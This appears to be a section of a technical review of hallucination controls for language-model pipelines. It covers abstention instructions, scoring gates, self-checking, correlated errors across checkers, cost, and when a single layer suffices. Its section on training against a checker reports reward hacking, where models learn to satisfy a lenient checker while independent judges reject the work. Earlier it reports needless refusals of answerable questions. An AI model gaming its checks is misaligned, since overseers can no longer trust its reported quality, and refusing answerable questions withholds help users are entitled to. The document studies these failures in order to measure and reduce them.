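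### Switching two layers on and off

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested each of two layers alone and together. One was an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, which is a soft constraint. The other was a gate that blocks an answer when

$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3}$$

is above 0.55. Here $A$ is the agreement among three samples, $P$ is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and $C$ is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The table gives the share of 50 test items on which each model hallucinated.

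| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |

The gate did worst when two sources conflicted. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hallucinated on 7 of the 10 such items because they consistently gave one source's answer. If one report gives revenue of 3.6 million, a correction gives 3.9 million, and the model answers 3.6 million every time, then $A$ and $P$ are 1. With $C$ at 0.5, the score is only 0.17. The instruction handled these conflicts, but it made the same two models refuse 1 of the 10 questions they could have answered.

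Hintsanen concludes that a pipeline benefits from both layers, but the results support this only weakly. For the two GPT-4o models, the combination did exactly as well as the instruction alone, including the unnecessary refusal, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo the difference was one item out of 50. In another test with 100 questions and no supplied text, the instruction made GPT-3.5 Turbo abstain on only 62, while the gate blocked all 100. But $C$ is zero without supplied text, which pushes the gate towards blocking every answer. The models are also old, and newer ones probably follow such instructions better.

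### One model as writer and checker

A post-generation check adds protection only if it catches errors that the generation-time constraints miss. The risk that it won't is greatest when the same model writes and checks the text. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six open models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71 percent of their wrong answers.

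The models were especially lenient toward their own errors. When they judged wrong answers from all six models without knowing which model had written each one, the odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it was the judge's own. A model that accepts half of the other models' errors would therefore accept 70 to 90 percent of its own. After five rounds of feeding the verdicts back, 67 to 96 percent of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had been approved, while at most 6 percent had been corrected.

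Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't fix this either, because the model repeated its error or made a compatible one 79 percent of the time. In a narrower test, the model first identified a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then examined the image for that detail without seeing either answer. This lowered false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that hid the answer. For the revenue record, the equivalent would be to ask which year the report gives for 4.2 million, instead of whether 4.2 million is correct.

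These were small models working with images, so the 71 percent probably doesn't apply to a strong model that checks text against a document. But other studies support the same conclusion. When Llama3-8B checked its own statements in Qian and colleagues' system, the citation score on 200 questions was 73.0, compared with 80.1 when the separate entailment model checked them.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models on mathematics, puzzles and knowledge questions in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They measured a checker by its gain, the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. In the worked example with both layers, 96.5 percent of the accepted answers are right, compared with 86 percent of all answers, so the gain is 10.5 points. Gains were smallest when a model checked itself, larger when it checked another model from the same family, and usually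 largest when it checked a model from a different family. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family. One likely reason is that newer models already check themselves while they reason, which leaves fewer errors for another check to find.

### Errors that different models share

Using another company's model helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from random picks. More accurate models made more similar errors, even across companies.

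Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two checkers each accept 20 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4 percent. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8 percent. Replacing one checker with a less similar one that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent. Replacing it instead with one that accepts only 10 percent of false claims, while the correlation stays at 0.36, reduces it to 6.3 percent. A designer who can't find a checker that is both less similar and more accurate should probably choose the more accurate one.

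Measurements on 15 open models support this. With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

Contradictions can reveal some of these shared errors without labels. For example, a program can test whether two models classify both "2023 revenue was above 4 million" and "2023 revenue was 4 million or less" as true. If both models do, they share an error. But if both classify only the false statement as true, the test misses the error.

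Checkers with different designs can share errors too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared how decision models and ordinary language models graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. On the most confident errors of Jev, a decision model, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Some of these shared errors may be differences in grading convention, since most judges graded more harshly than people did.

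Adding more checkers of the same kind won't catch errors that all of them miss. In *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025), the share of errors left can't fall below the share that none of the checkers can detect. If no checker could detect 42 of the 140 wrong answers in the worked example, at least 42 would remain after any number of checks. The paper recommends adding new evidence, tools or human expertise instead. For the misprinted revenue figure, reading the company's correction would help more than having ten more models read the same report.

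### Training a model against its checker

A checker becomes less reliable when the model it checks is trained to satisfy it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to meet written criteria for medical and scientific answers, with another model checking which criteria each answer met. Three stronger models from different companies, which were not used in the training, judged the same answers.

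When GPT-4o mini was the training checker, the scores it gave kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Among criteria the checker had newly credited since the last measurement, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With a stronger training checker, this share stayed between 15 and 28 percent. Both checkers made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or a statement that was merely on the right topic.

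In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), training a model against a lenient checker raised its score from that checker to 0.974, but its score from an exact checker fell from 0.731 to 0.692.

Training for factuality has a related problem. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reproduced five training methods on a common benchmark and found almost no significant improvement over the original model. One method rewarded any claim that the evidence supported, and 36 percent of its biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the question. The reproductions weren't exact, and the one for this method used only a tenth of the original training, so the original versions may work better.

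A pipeline can exploit its checker's errors without any training if it retries until an answer passes. Suppose a model gets a hard question right 10 percent of the time, and the checker accepts 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. A single attempt delivers a wrong answer 18 percent of the time and usually delivers nothing. With unlimited retries, the pipeline always delivers an answer, and that answer is wrong 67 percent of the time. Limiting retries reduces this risk. A pipeline that uses a checker to train, steer or select the output needs a different checker, or preferably human labels, to measure the result.

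### Cost and delay

A mask usually adds less overhead than a post-generation check. In Ma and colleagues' tests on car software, adding a mask to a prompt that already included the schema raised the number of structurally correct outputs from 45 of 60 to all 60. The average request time fell from 13.5 to 10.4 seconds because the outputs were shorter. The mask blocked the model's most likely token at fewer than 1 percent of steps.

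The cost of checking depends mostly on the checker. In Rao and Callison-Burch's main comparison, about 5,000 verdicts cost 6 cents and took 29 seconds with Jev, compared with about 20 dollars and 16 minutes with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Across all their tests, language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as decision models and took 5 to 350 times as long, often without being more accurate.

With five passages, Qian and colleagues' system can need 12 calls to the language model for one answer, plus the entailment checks, compared with one call for an ordinary prompt. A checker delays the first words a user sees unless the pipeline shows text before checking it, whereas a mask lets the user read while the model writes.

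Human review can cost more than all of this computation. Suppose a check costs 1 cent per answer, reviewing a flagged answer costs 1 euro, and the reviewer always recognises an error. In the worked example, 14 percent of the constrained answers are wrong and the checker flags 19.8 percent. The check saves money if an average error costs more than about 1.90 euros. If only 1 percent of the answers were wrong, the same checker would still flag 10.7 percent, and an average error would have to cost more than about 14.60 euros.

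### When one layer is enough

A check is redundant if it tests something the software already guarantees. Suppose a customer enters a product code and a program copies the price from the company's price list into the answer. Comparing the price with the same list can't find an error. If the model instead chooses the code from a description, it can choose the wrong product, so the pipeline needs to check that choice, but it still doesn't need to check the copied price.

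A pipeline can also omit the checker when errors do little harm and are easy to correct, as with suggested tags for a photo collection. Human review of a draft is a weaker reason to omit it, because a reader can easily overlook a wrong figure beside a genuine quotation.

Other pipelines are better off without the constraint. A summary for a human reader has no strict format to enforce, and a schema might force the model to fill in fields that the source doesn't cover. Where a program reads the output, a mask is usually worth keeping even if the model rarely breaks the format, because the mask adds little overhead and a single malformed record can stop the program.

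A developer should label a sample of constrained outputs by hand before leaving out the checker. The validity rate cannot replace these labels, because all 1,000 constrained answers in the worked example are valid but 140 are wrong.
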